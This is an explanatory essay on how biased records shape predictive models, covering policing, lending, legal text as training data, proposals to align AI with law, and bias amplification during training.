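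Neither pair of figures gives the true rate. Perhaps 20 drivers in each group of 1,000 were carrying contraband, and the police missed 10 of the Black drivers and 13 of the white ones. The records can't show whether this happened, because they don't include what unsearched drivers were carrying, just as a bank's records don't include whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

Now suppose the officers become more biased and search another 100 Black drivers who look less suspicious than the first 100. They find contraband on 4 of them, bringing the total to 14 out of 200 drivers searched.

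| What the model predicts | Training population | Black drivers before | Black drivers after | White drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband | Searched drivers only | 10% | 7% | 14% |
| A search that finds contraband | All drivers | 1.0% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| A search | All drivers | 10% | 20% | 5% |

When there is more bias against Black drivers, the model trained on searches predicts a lower risk for them, and the other two models predict a higher risk. Rambachan and Roth call the first effect *bias reversal* and the second *bias inheritance*, and prove that both hold in general under certain assumptions.

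In their model, an officer gains 1 from finding contraband and pays a cost *c* for each search, so an unbiased officer searches anyone whose chance of carrying contraband is at least *c*. A biased officer also gains *τ* from searching a Black person. The rule then becomes:

search a white person if chance ≥ c

search a Black person if chance ≥ c − τ

If *c* is 0.12 and *τ* is 0.07, the officer searches white people when the chance of finding something reaches 12%, and Black people when it reaches 5%. The officer judges this chance partly from things the data do not record, such as nervous behaviour. When the threshold is high, the people searched are unusually suspicious in these unrecorded ways, so the model overestimates the risk of everyone who resembles them in the data. Lowering the threshold for Black people means that less suspicious people are searched too, which reduces the overestimate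 for that group. If officers searched every Black person, the overestimate for that group would disappear.

The same reasoning applies to hiring and lending, where bias produces fewer records instead of more. If the loan officers at the invented bank demanded more of minority applicants, those who got loans would have been unusually impressive in conversation. They would repay more often than majority borrowers with the same income and job history, so a model trained on repayment would favour minority applicants. A model trained on the officers' decisions would instead reproduce their bias against those applicants. Likewise, a manager who favours a group by hiring its weaker candidates creates records that make the group look worse.

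Rambachan and Roth tested the theory on New York City's stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013, which cover more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches. They deleted some of the searches to imitate officers with different degrees of bias. They also hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the final models to simulate unrecorded information. As the simulated bias against Black people increased, a model trained to predict contraband among the remaining searches placed fewer Black people in the riskier half, while models trained to predict whether someone would be searched, or would be searched and found with contraband, placed more of them there. The simulation shows that the mechanism works with realistic data, but it doesn't show how biased New York's police were, because the researchers created the bias themselves.

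Bias reversal means only that the model treats a group better than it would have if the same officers had been less biased. Rambachan and Roth take no position on whether the model is fair in either case. The result requires that officers have useful information missing from the data, that their bias takes the form of a lower bar for one group, and that the outcome itself is measured honestly, which fails if an officer plants evidence. If the model cannot use race and race cannot be inferred from its other features, greater bias among officers can make the model treat the group either better or worse.

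Bias reversal requires an outcome measured without bias, which limits how far the result counts against Mayson. Whether a search finds drugs meets that requirement, but the risk scores she writes about usually predict rearrest, which depends on whom police choose to arrest. Bias reversal therefore gives little reassurance about those scores. Rambachan and Roth refute premise 2 as a general rule, since discrimination can leave records in which the mistreated group looks better than it otherwise would. They don't dispute premise 3, and the model trained on searches reproduces the 10% and 14% in its data, as Mayson would expect.

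### Is it wrong to act on an accurate prediction?

Suppose now that the records are accurate and the difference between the groups is real, as at the invented bank where minority borrowers default more often because a large employer refused for decades to hire them. In its barest form, the case for acting on the bank's predictions is:

1. An institution may base its decisions on how likely a person is to repay, do a job well or commit a crime.
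2. The prediction of that likelihood is accurate.
3. It doesn't matter how the person came to have that likelihood.
4. It doesn't matter how such decisions affect inequality between groups.
5. Therefore, the institution does nothing wrong by acting on the prediction.

Complaints about biased data usually attack the claim of accuracy. The philosophical dispute is about what remains once everyone has accepted it.

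Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, rejects premise 3, that the history behind a prediction is irrelevant. She argues that people have a moral reason not to *compound* an earlier injustice. Someone compounds an injustice by treating it, or its immediate effects, as a reason for a decision that makes the victim even worse off. In her clearest example, Amy has suffered domestic abuse and is therefore more likely to die in the coming year. A life insurer that charges her more has assessed her risk accurately, but it uses the abuse as a reason to make her worse off.

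Hellman extends the principle to the case of Aliyah, who lacks the skills employers want because the state unjustly underfunded her school. An employer that rejects her for lacking those skills, without considering her schooling, still compounds the injustice in Hellman's view, because it chose its hiring criteria knowing that some applicants had been denied a fair education. The duty not to compound injustice is one consideration among several, so the employer may hire someone else if it has strong enough reasons. But Hellman stresses in the version published in 2023 that better data would not remove the unfairness.

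A well-known healthcare case looks similar but is easier to judge. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes an algorithm that chose patients for extra care by using their past medical costs as a proxy for their future needs. American healthcare had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm wrongly ranked Black patients as less in need. It compounded an injustice, but even someone who cares only about accuracy would object to its errors.

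### Eidelson's answer to Hellman

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, agrees that accurate predictions can be objectionable but thinks Hellman has misidentified the reason. He rejects premise 4, that effects on inequality between groups are irrelevant. He argues that disadvantage does more harm when it follows a visible trait such as race than when the same amount is scattered at random. Employers come to treat the trait as a sign of low skill, people who expect rejection invest less in their skills, and the stereotype becomes more accurate. Segregation concentrates the losses in the same families and neighbourhoods, and stigma makes everyone else less inclined to help. Decisions based on accurate predictions keep this pattern going, and even an employer who knew for certain which applicants would perform best would contribute to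 it.

Eidelson tests Hellman's principle by trying to set aside other factors that might make her examples seem wrong. One is that the victims are already badly off. That is a reason to help them, but it applies equally to people whose misfortune was nobody's fault. Another is what the decision expresses, since an insurer that uses domestic abuse to set prices can seem to accept the abuse. Eidelson doubts that any separate wrong remains once these factors are set aside.

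Eidelson's main counterexample is a personality test that a state uses to decide which prisoners to release early. The test measures a tendency to violence. Child abuse can increase this tendency, but the tendency would predict violent crime even if there were no child abuse. One prisoner fails the test but would have passed if he had not been abused as a child. Eidelson thinks the state owes this man what it owes anyone else who is equally badly off, equally responsible for their situation and equally dangerous. Hellman still thinks the state wrongs him, and suggests in her reply that she and Eidelson may simply have different intuitions.

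To follow Hellman's principle, a lender would need to know whether discrimination caused an applicant's low income, and loan files rarely contain that information. Eidelson's approach needs only statistics about groups. It can also explain what is wrong with an unnecessary height requirement that excludes most women, even though no past injustice made women shorter. But it gives the individual no complaint of her own. Amy's objection to her insurance premium would depend on whether abused women form a visible group whose disadvantages reinforce one another, which seems irrelevant.

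Eidelson's argument also depends on what happens after the decision. If a bank relaxed its rules so that more Black applicants got mortgages, and many of them then lost their homes, the gap between the groups might grow. On his view, the stricter rules would then be better, even though they produce a larger disparity in lending.

### Would the evidence work in a just world?

In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) suggest a test between these positions. They ask whether a piece of evidence would still predict the outcome in a similar society without the relevant injustice. To apply the test, one identifies the mechanism that links the evidence to the outcome, removes any unjust part and checks whether the link remains.

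A postcode predicts creditworthiness largely because it reflects who had access to wealth in a segregated society, so using it probably carries that inequality forward. Camera footage of a robbery does not, because it would identify the robber in a just society too. Records of past crime carry inequality forward in some cases but not others. They predict pickpocketing at a busy station because of the crowds, but they predict violence in a poor neighbourhood partly because of segregation and underfunded schools.

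Loi and colleagues therefore reject premise 3 only in part. They think the history of a prediction matters when the prediction would not work without the injustice, and that it then counts against punitive uses such as extra patrols or refusing treatment. Aliyah's employer would pass their test, because a lack of skills would predict poor performance in any society. The personality test in Eidelson's example would also pass. Their position on both cases is closer to Eidelson's than to Hellman's.

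Nobody can observe a society without segregation to see which predictors still work there. Loi and colleagues reply that reasonable confidence is enough, which may be true for a single factor such as a postcode. But the test is much harder to apply to a model that combines hundreds of features, some of which depend only slightly on past injustice.

### The case for using accurate predictions

The strongest reason to use accurate predictions, even when they differ between groups, is that ignoring them can hurt the people we mean to help. In a study by Richard Berk that Mayson describes, a tool adjusted to flag the same share of Black and white juveniles missed 98% of rearrests for violent crime among Black juveniles and 92% among white juveniles. To the extent that those arrests reflected real crimes, many of the victims would have been Black. Loi and colleagues make a similar point about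 a scarce drug that works less well in people with diabetes. Poverty and pollution may explain why diabetes is more common in some communities, but giving patients a drug that will not help them does not correct that.

Accurate predictions can also direct help to people who need it. If unstable housing predicts that a patient will miss appointments, a hospital can use the prediction to deny treatment or to arrange transport. Loi and colleagues argue that the case for using a prediction to help people is stronger when the prediction depends on past injustice. Mayson takes much the same position on crime. She accepts that a risk score should ignore how a person became risky, but denies that risk alone can justify punishment. She would therefore restrict premise 1, the claim that institutions may act on risk.

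This solution suits courts and hospitals better than employers and lenders. A bank could offer Ben Ortiz a smaller first loan, but an employer with one vacancy must reject all but one applicant. Mayson accepts that algorithms for allocating loans, housing or education might need goals besides accuracy, and that some of these algorithms should not faithfully reflect the past.

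## Legal and regulatory text as a record of past bias

Courts publish their decisions so that later courts can follow them. In common-law countries such as the United States, a higher court's decision is *precedent*, so lower courts must apply its reasoning to similar cases until a higher court overrules it or a legislature changes the law. Lawyers therefore need old decisions as well as new ones, and publishers keep both. *Gender and Racial Stereotype Detection in Legal Opinion Word Embeddings* (Matthews, Hudzina and Sepehr, 2022) analysed more than 12 million US judicial opinions, the oldest from 1650.

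*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) reports that the data used to train leading language models contain extensive collections of case law, legislation and other legal writing. *Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass et al., 2022) presents a dataset for training language models, with about 256 gigabytes of court opinions, contracts, regulations and legislative records from 35 sources.

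Outdated law is hard to recognise in such data. When a legislature repeals a statute or a court overrules a decision, the earlier text stays unchanged. Commercial databases attach warnings to overruled decisions, but a developer who copies only the opinions loses those warnings. Dates are of limited help, because a contract case from 1850 may still bind courts when a school case from 1950 does not. The same document can also contain both outdated and current law, since a court that strikes down a discriminatory statute usually quotes it first.

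### Discriminatory rules that remain in the record

In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the US Supreme Court ruled that a free Black person descended from enslaved Africans "is not a citizen within the meaning of the Constitution". The Fourteenth Amendment reversed that rule in 1868, but nothing in the text of the opinion indicates that the rule no longer applies.

In Virginia, it was a felony for a white person to marry a "colored person" until the Supreme Court struck down the law in *Loving v. Virginia* (1967). The Court's opinion quotes the law, so its wording remains in published case law.

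In the first half of the twentieth century, many private property deeds in the United States barred future owners from selling or renting to Black people, and the Federal Housing Administration's 1938 underwriting manual recommended such clauses. The Supreme Court made them unenforceable in *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), and Congress outlawed them in the Fair Housing Act of 1968. Many of the clauses are still in county land records because a later sale adds a new deed without deleting the old one.

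Some rules that treat races differently are still in force. The 1978 federal workplace standard for cotton dust requires employers to test how much air a worker can blow out in one second and compare the result with the amount expected for that person. For Black workers, the original standard multiplied the expected amount by 0.85. If the expected amount before this adjustment is 4 litres, and a white worker and a Black worker each blow out 3 litres, the white worker has 75% of the expected amount but the Black worker has 88%, because the Black worker's expected amount is reduced to 3.4 litres. Workers below 80% were entitled to a check-up every six months instead of every year, so the white worker could get closer monitoring than a Black worker with the same reading.

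A 2019 revision replaced that multiplier with reference values that still differ by race. Surveys find that average lung function differs by race, but poverty and pollution can lower a group's average, so adjusting for race may treat damaged lungs as normal. A model that learned this rule would have learned current law correctly.

### Women and work in 6.7 million decisions

A few examples cannot show how common biased language is. In *Sexism in the Judiciary*, Baker Gillis (2021) searched 6.7 million US state court decisions from a collection released by Harvard for differences in how courts write about men and women.

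Baker Gillis sorted sentences by whether they contained male or female pronouns and first names, then scored each word by how much more often it appeared in one set than in the other. The scoring adjusts for rare words, whose frequencies can easily differ by chance. Apart from pronouns and legal terms, "office" was the most male word and "husband" the most female. None of the 250 most female words were about employment, and none of the 250 most male words were about family.

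The next step was to train word embeddings on the decisions and measure whether the employment and family words lay closer to male or female terms. Employment words leaned towards men by 0.19 and family words towards women by 0.22. Both figures are large compared with the standard deviation of 0.07 across the 20,000 most common words. By contrast, a ready-made list of eight career words from Caliskan and colleagues' original test leaned towards men by just 0.03, and using only some of them gave a slight lean towards women.

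The choice of words probably explains part of the contrast. Baker Gillis picked words because courts already used them unevenly for men and women, then tested them on the same decisions, so a large result was likely. The figures are good evidence of which subjects are linked to men or women in case law, but they exaggerate how gendered the language of work is in general.

The word counts also do not show what judges thought. If women mostly came to court over divorce and inheritance, while men came over contracts and injuries at work, an unprejudiced judge would have produced similar counts. Some of the vocabulary is harder to explain this way. When Baker Gillis had a computer group the most gendered words, one of the female groups included "lewd", "unchaste" and "seduced", and one of the male groups included "shot", "drunk" and "fight", though old statutes on seduction and prostitution used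 some of the same words.

The pattern weakened over time. Baker Gillis divided the past century into five-year periods and found that employment words were associated more with men until about 1980, after which the bias stayed close to zero. The first employment word on the female list was "housework", in 1950, and the first family word on the male list was "wife", in 2005.

This decline closely followed women's entry into paid work. Changes in the gap between women's and men's participation accounted for about 87% of the variation in how gendered the language was. This figure is weak evidence of causation, because two trends that run in one direction for decades will correlate strongly whether or not one causes the other. It is consistent with reflection, since the courts' language changed along with the society they were describing. But language and workforce participation are measured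 on different scales, so comparing them cannot show whether the courts' language was more unequal than the workforce.

### Names and court outcomes

Matthews and colleagues, who worked for the legal publisher Thomson Reuters, adapted the Word Embedding Association Test to court opinions. The original test relies on first names, but an opinion typically gives a person's first name once and then uses the surname. So for comparisons by race, they chose surnames whose bearers had a more than 90% chance of belonging to a particular racial group, according to the 2010 census.

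They also added two sets of legal words to the test's pleasant and unpleasant ones. The first contrasts terms of approval, such as "honorable", with terms of criticism, such as "baseless". The second contrasts outcomes such as "granted" and "denied". The results below are effect sizes, which range from −2 to 2, and 0.5 is considered a medium effect. A positive value means the male terms were closer than the female terms to the favourable words.

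| Male and female terms | Pleasant or unpleasant | Legal approval or criticism | "Granted" or "denied" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words such as "man" and "woman" | −0.20 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Judges' first names | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0.60 |
| First names from the original test | 0.21 | −0.20 | 0.51 |

Female judges' names were closer than male judges' names to pleasant words, but also closer to "denied". Asian and Pacific Islander surnames were much closer than European surnames to pleasant words, but also much closer to words of legal criticism. Hispanic surnames scored slightly worse than European ones on the general test of pleasantness and much worse on both legal tests. A developer who checked a legal AI system only with the general test would miss most of this bias.

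Matthews and colleagues tested whether leaving out old opinions reduces bias by training embeddings on opinions from 1865 to 2020, then on progressively shorter periods, the shortest being 2000 to 2020. African American and Hispanic surnames were closer than European surnames to unfavourable legal words in every period, with moderate to large effects. Dropping older opinions slightly weakened the link with criticism but hardly changed the link with denials. For Asian and Pacific Islander surnames, the link with denials was strongest in the most recent period.

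The outcome test is hard to interpret. It counts "affirmed" as favourable and "vacated" as unfavourable, but someone who appeals against a conviction wins if the court vacates it. The test also cannot separate prejudice from differences in the kinds of cases people bring. If people with Hispanic surnames brought more immigration appeals, and courts rejected most such appeals, those surnames would appear near "denied" even if judges treated every appellant fairly. The names of male and female judges are also a problem, because judges usually decide requests rather than make them.

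Matthews and colleagues also found a strong association between men and careers in opinions from 2000 onwards, whereas Baker Gillis found almost none for employment words after 1980. The two results may be compatible because Matthews and colleagues compared career words with family words, so a lasting association between women and family would produce a positive result even if career words had become neutral.

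### From biased text to a harmed client

Neither study shows that a legal AI system has harmed anyone, but Matthews and colleagues describe how one could. A program might extract the results of motions (requests to a court) from millions of opinions but miss some successful motions by people with African American surnames. A lawyer in a diverse district who consulted its statistics would then think that motions there fail more often than they do, and might advise a client to settle a case worth fighting. The mistake would be hard to notice because the lawyer would see only the totals.

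For this to happen, the program would have to rely on the biased association, the errors would have to be large enough to distort the statistics, and lawyers would have to act on those statistics. Matthews and colleagues tested only the embeddings, and Baker Gillis left the effects on AI systems to later research. These embeddings give each word a single list of numbers, while current language models adjust a word's representation to the sentence around it, so an effect size measured in the embeddings cannot predict how a language model will behave. A more informative test would give a working legal AI system the same case file twice, changing only the surname, and compare its predictions.

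Software that predicts or writes rulings can repeat past bias in ways that a test comparing its treatment of different surnames would not detect. Valvoda and colleagues argue in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* that many systems trained on court judgments are in effect models of judges. In common-law countries, judges develop the law as well as apply it. A model trained on American decisions up to 1953 would have learned that courts accepted racially separate schools. It would probably have predicted that segregation would survive *Brown v. Board of Education* the following year, because it would have been imitating earlier judges.

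Valvoda and colleagues thought the language models of the time fell far short of what this part of a judge's job requires. Models have improved greatly since, but they also argued that automating judges would still be ethically troubling even if models matched human ability.

### Why the Pile of Law kept racist text

Henderson and colleagues left offensive material in the Pile of Law mainly because models need it to understand civil rights law. To learn what *Loving* decided, for example, a model must learn what Virginia had prohibited. They also note that government decisions are of great public interest and may still bind people. They argue that slurs in recent legal writing appear mostly in quotations, such as a judge's account of what a supervisor called an employee, because professional rules forbid lawyers and judges to use such language themselves.

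Their tests of existing filters support the decision. They gave Supreme Court sentences to four toxicity filters, programs that estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely a passage is to be abusive.

| Passage | profanity-check | Perspective | Detoxify | Toxigen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dred Scott* (1857) denies Black people citizenship | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| *Loving* (1967) quotes the marriage ban | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
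| *Hunter v. Erickson* (1969) discusses protection against discrimination | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.81 |

All four filters rated the passage from *Loving* more toxic than the one from *Dred Scott*. In *Hunter*, the Court struck down a rule in Akron, Ohio, that made it harder to pass laws against housing discrimination. One filter gave a toxicity score of 0.81 to the Court's remark that "The majority needs no protection against discrimination." A developer who discarded every document containing a sentence rated toxic could therefore delete *Loving* and *Hunter* and keep *Dred Scott*.

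There are two likely reasons. *Dred Scott* expresses racism in formal, old-fashioned language, which filters built for modern text handle badly. Some filters also do not distinguish quoting a racist rule from endorsing it. The share of sentences in civil rights cases that the filters marked as toxic rose sharply between 1950 and 1970, when the Supreme Court was dismantling legal segregation and probably quoting the laws it struck down.

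Filters can also miss plainly abusive text. Henderson and colleagues took the 5,000 sentences that Toxigen rated most toxic and added the two sentences before and after each one. The toxicity scores fell by 55 to 57 percentage points. Some drops were justified because the added sentences showed that the court was quoting someone, but others occurred in passages that were still offensive in context.

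Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the material has drawbacks. Some models of the time could process only 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, at once. If a racist quotation fills most of that space, the model learns from it as if it were the court's own words. They also could not measure how much stereotyping the collection contains in text without slurs.

Their argument about civil rights law shows that a legal model needs the text of *Dred Scott*, but not that the model will learn how to treat it. To learn this, the model must connect the opinion with the Fourteenth Amendment and the later cases that rejected it during training. That is easy for such a famous case, but it is much harder to connect an obscure county rule with its repeal when the legislature repealed it without comment.

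### Using law to teach values

Models may pick up old values from legal text by accident, but *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) proposes that developers use law deliberately to teach AI systems what society values. The proposal is part of research on *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act according to human goals and values.

Nay starts from the fact that developers must give an AI system some standard of conduct. No ethical theory is generally accepted, and nobody elected the developers to choose one. In a democracy, however, legislation comes from an accepted procedure for settling such disagreements. Legislators risk losing their seats if they misjudge the public, so Nay treats statutes as a kind of opinion poll that covers more subjects than real polls do. Court decisions give examples of how general rules apply to particular situations. Legislators can also amend the law as public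 opinion changes, but no comparable procedure exists for revising an ethical theory that a company has built into its product.

In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) compares the usual role of law to that of an umpire, who penalises bad conduct, and argues that law could also act as a coach. For example, an AI assistant could learn from the law of agency how to serve the person it acts for without deceiving others. He also argues that law is easier to learn than ethics, because there are many recorded decisions and lawyers usually agree on what is legal. He notes that appeal courts uphold over 90% of federal trial courts' decisions. But this figure measures agreement among judges, who can agree on an unjust rule.

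Law mostly forbids things, so Boeglin looks to public spending for evidence of what society wants to encourage. An AI system might infer from this spending that people value childhood education more than adult education, and local sports teams more than graffiti collectives. But a city may subsidise its football team because the owners have influence, and a system that treats the budget as a record of public values will mistake that influence for public preference.

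### What if the law is unjust?

Nay and Boeglin both recognise that law can perpetuate past injustice. Nay concedes that law partly reflects "historically contingent political power". Boeglin acknowledges complaints that law is unrepresentative even in democracies and reinforces an unequal distribution of power and money. He is also uneasy about AI systems that would absorb the values of countries where the law endorses discrimination by race, religion or sex.

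Boeglin's main reply is that if a law is unjust, people should change it for everyone. He sees no reason to hold AI systems to different rules from the ones humans impose on themselves. He adds that developers have to choose some standard, and that the alternatives are harder to apply and have weaker claims to legitimacy.

This reply is strongest when an AI system only has to obey the law in force. If a legislature repeals a discriminatory statute, a law-abiding assistant can stop applying it the next day. A system that learns its values from a legal archive is different, because the archive still contains the repealed statute and the decisions that applied it. In their survey, Kolt, Boeglin and colleagues consider it an advantage that law updates itself through existing procedures. But they acknowledge that developers would have to keep revising their legal materials and tests, and that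 incorporating frequent changes into AI systems is a technical challenge.

The archive matters even more if developers follow another of Boeglin's suggestions. Drawing on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, he says that where the law gives no clear answer, an AI system could look for deeper moral principles that make sense of the law as a whole. The principles it found would depend on which laws it included and how much weight it gave each. American law includes two and a half centuries of rules about race, and someone would have to decide whether *Dred Scott* is evidence of its principles or a violation of them.

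Even current law can be a poor guide. An assistant that strictly followed Virginia law in 1966 would have refused to help an interracial couple arrange a wedding. Boeglin could reply that human officials were under the same law and that the proper remedy was to change it, as the Supreme Court did a year later. But the case reached the Court only because Richard and Mildred Loving had been convicted of breaking that law, by marrying in Washington, D.C., and returning home to Virginia.

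Kolt and colleagues describe legal compliance as a "lower bound", necessary but not sufficient for safe and ethical AI. Yet they accept that strict compliance can be unjust, that civil disobedience is sometimes right, and that AI systems that never resisted the law could create new problems. These concessions are hard to reconcile with the idea of a lower bound, because the Virginia assistant would have done better by not complying with the law. They list whether AI systems should give effect to oppressive laws as an open question.

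Nay suggests, as a subject for research, giving some legal data more weight than others. More recent legislation might better reflect current attitudes, and researchers could estimate how far a law expresses the views of groups that had little political power when it passed. Matthews and colleagues found that the associations they measured persisted in court opinions written after 2000. This is a reason for caution about relying on dates, although Nay's suggestion about recency concerns legislation, not court opinions.

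Someone has to decide which laws are tainted by injustice and by how much. Nay prefers law to ethics because people disagree about ethics, but they would disagree in the same way about how much weight to give each law. He partly accepts this, writing that ethics should guide how legal data is selected and processed. The proposal then loses some of its appeal, because unelected developers would again be making moral choices.

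Developers could avoid some of those choices by relying on the law's own corrections. The Fourteenth Amendment overturned *Dred Scott*, and *Loving* struck down Virginia's ban on interracial marriage, so a developer could disregard both old rules as evidence of present values without needing an outside theory. This would not help with unjust rules that no court or legislature has yet rejected. If the race-specific values in the cotton-dust standard are unfair, for example, a system that relied on legal corrections would still treat them as evidence of what society wants.

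## Amplification inside a single model

A single round of training can amplify a disparity, even before anyone retrains a model on its own decisions. In the hypothetical bank's archive, the two groups have approval rates of 60% and 40%, a gap of 20 percentage points. Under the model, the rates are 65% and 35%, a gap of 30 points. BiasAmp, the measure from *BRIDGE the Gap*, is the difference between these gaps, or 10 points.

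That formula handles two groups and one outcome. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, used a more general measure that Wang and Russakovsky had proposed. For each group *a* and outcome *t*, it starts with the change in the rate:

Δ(a, t) = model's rate of *t* in group *a* − data's rate of *t* in group *a*

BiasAmp(A→T) = average of ±Δ(a, t) over all groups and outcomes

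A is the set of groups and T the set of outcomes. The arrow means that the measure covers the group's influence on the predicted outcome, not the reverse. The sign is plus if the outcome is more common in that group than it would be with no link between group and outcome, and minus otherwise, so any strengthening of an existing link counts as positive. At the bank, majority approvals rise by 5 points and minority approvals fall by 5, while refusals move the opposite way. All four changes count as +5, so the average is +5. With two groups and two outcomes, this measure is always half the change in the gap, so figures from papers that use different measures are not directly comparable.

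*BRIDGE the Gap* also splits its own measure into types of error. Let FP be the share of a group that the model approves although the officers declined them, and FN the share that it declines although the officers approved them. Then:

BiasAmp = (FP majority − FP minority) + (FN minority − FN majority)

If the bank's model wrongly approves 10% of majority applicants and wrongly declines 5%, it approves 5 points more of them than the labels do. If it wrongly approves 5% of minority applicants and wrongly declines 10%, it approves 5 points fewer, so the gap between the groups grows by 10 points. "Wrongly" means only that the model disagrees with the label. A model can therefore amplify the gap only if it disagrees with some labels and those disagreements, on balance, favour the group that was already ahead.

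### How rewarding accuracy can widen a gap

Research on this problem largely goes back to *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which studied software that describes photographs. In the training images, 67% of the people shown cooking were women. Suppose a model has to name the sex of someone who is cooking, and the kitchen is the only clue.

| Strategy | Share of answers that are "woman" | Share of answers that are right |
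|---|---|---|
| Always answer "woman" | 100% | 67% |
| Answer "woman" at random 67% of the time | 67% | 56% |

The second strategy keeps the proportion in the data, but its random answers match the photograph with a probability of only 0.67 × 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.33, or about 0.56. Training that rewards correct answers therefore favours the first strategy, which widens the gap from 34 points to 100.

Most photographs contain other clues, so the effect is usually smaller. Because women outnumber men two to one, a model makes the fewest errors by answering "man" only if the details are more than twice as typical of men cooking as of women cooking. If the person's sex were obvious in half of the photographs and impossible to tell in the rest, a model that got the clear ones right and answered "woman" for the others would report men in about 16.5% of cases. Zhao and colleagues' model reported men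 in 16%. The match shows that ordinary guessing can produce an effect of that size, though it doesn't prove that the model worked this way.

The widening comes from turning a score into a decision. If 67% of the unclear photographs in the data show women, a model could match the data exactly by giving each one a 67% chance of showing a woman. It would still label all of them "woman", because 67% is above one half. Similarly, a lender might reproduce an existing gap if it used such scores to set interest rates, but would amplify the gap if it used them to accept or refuse applicants.

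Zhao and colleagues measured the effect across 212 activities in one collection of images and 66 kinds of object in another. For each, they compared the share of the more common sex in the training data with its share in the model's predictions on new images. The share rose by an average of 5.0 points for activities and 3.6 points for objects. The rise was larger, at 7.2 and 8.1 points respectively, where one sex made up over 70% of the training examples. Men were 40% of the people shown serving in the training images but 12% in the predictions.

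Amplification varied widely around these averages, and only 46% of the activities showed any. The activity model also scored only about 24% on its standard test, and a weak model has to guess more often. The share of women among predicted cooks rises if the model labels a male cook "woman" or labels a woman who is doing something else "cooking", and the measure cannot distinguish these two mistakes. Wang and Russakovsky's directional measure counts them separately.

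### When amplification occurs

Hall and colleagues wanted to control the bias exactly, so they used artificial groups. They took standard collections of small pictures, randomly assigned each kind of object to a "positive" or a "negative" class, and inverted some of the pictures, as in a photographic negative. The inverted and normal pictures were the two groups. In one setting, they inverted 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones, so inversion predicted the class fairly well even though it had nothing to do with the object shown.

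| What they varied | What happened to amplification |
|---|---|
| Bias in the data | None in balanced data; it generally grew with the bias, then vanished or turned negative when group and class matched completely |
| Size of the network | Lowest at a middle size, higher for both small and large networks |
| Amount of training data | Highest at a middle amount, lower with very little or a great deal |
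| Length of training | Strongest early, then declining, with a slight rise near the end |
| Ease of recognising the group | Mostly positive when the group was easier to recognise than the class, and negative when it was harder |

The last row probably explains several of the others. Early in training, or when the network is small, a model relies most on the pattern that is easiest to learn. If that pattern is the group, the model amplifies the bias. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the model had to predict inversion and the object was the group, the model instead reduced the bias early in training. Large networks can learn both patterns, and Hall and colleagues suspect that these networks use the group to make their predictions more confident.

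This result is discouraging for hiring and lending, where a name or postcode is easier to read than someone's ability or reliability. But it comes from images with two classes and two artificial groups, and needs testing on records of people.

Hall and colleagues recommend adjusting a model's size, training time and other settings to reduce amplification, as developers do to reduce errors. The two goals can conflict. One setting penalises large weights to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely, and the penalty that minimised amplification was almost three times as strong as the one that gave the best accuracy. Measuring amplification also requires knowing who belongs to which group, and many developers avoid collecting that information.

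### Why small groups can lose out

Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, give a mathematical account of why bias is often strongest early in training. They study gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model's weights, which always moves in the direction that reduces the average error fastest. They split the error into two parts:

L = L₁ + L₀

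L₁ comes from the majority's records and L₀ from the minority's. A *stereotypical* solution is one that training would reach using L₁ alone. A *representative* solution takes both L₁ and L₀ into account.

Bachoc and colleagues assume that the slope and curvature of L₀ never exceed a small number τ, which is likely when the minority is small, and that L₁ curves by at least δ near its solutions. Under these and some further technical conditions, they prove that every representative solution lies within 4τ/δ of a stereotypical one. Training therefore moves toward almost the same point whether or not it uses the minority's records. To learn the information specific to the minority, it must cover the short distance between the two solutions, where the slopes are so slight that progress is very slow.

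They tested this on a set of pictures in which the minority made up about 3%. The weights of the two solutions differed by only 0.6%, but moving from the stereotypical solution to the representative one took an average of 469 passes through the data. An ordinary training run lasts a few hundred passes, so a developer could easily stop before the model had learned much about the minority.

*BRIDGE the Gap* examines automated scoring in which high-scoring answers by English learners make up less than 1% of all answers. Because each group influences gradient descent in proportion to its share of the data, the model learns what a good answer looks like almost entirely from other students. It then tends to mark down English learners who know the science but phrase it differently, which widens the gap in scores.

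Ignoring a minority can also narrow a gap. In the earlier example, loan officers approved northerners earning over $30,000 but required $36,000 from southerners. If southerners had been only 3% of applicants, a model that fit only the northerners' data would have applied the $30,000 rule to everyone, and the gap would have disappeared. Majority-first training harms a minority whose good answers or reliable borrowers look different from the majority's, but it can help a minority whose labels are unfairly harsh.

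### COMPAS and the disparity in risk scores

The best-known recent claim of amplification concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk of reoffending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used records published by the news organisation ProPublica and reported that Black people received scores 12% to 19% higher than other people, all else being equal, and that common models worsen the racial disparity.

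The range of 12% to 19% comes from three methods of comparing similar people. One gives more weight to records from people whose characteristics are rare in their group, another matches Black people with similar people of other races, and the third uses many decision trees to sort people into small sets of similar people. Each method attributes the remaining difference in scores to race.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai then trained a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted facts about a person and turns the total into a probability. They measured disparity with a ratio that is 1 when two groups fare equally and approaches 0 as the disparity grows. The ratio was 0.482 in the data and 0.376 in the model's predictions. As they interpret the ratio, Black people were 2.07 times as likely as white people to be rated high-risk in the data and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions.

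The distance from equality therefore grew from 0.518 to 0.624, an increase of about 21%. Elsewhere, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai attribute 21% of the final disparity to the model and 79% to the data. This is a mistake, because the added 0.107 is about 17% of the final 0.624.

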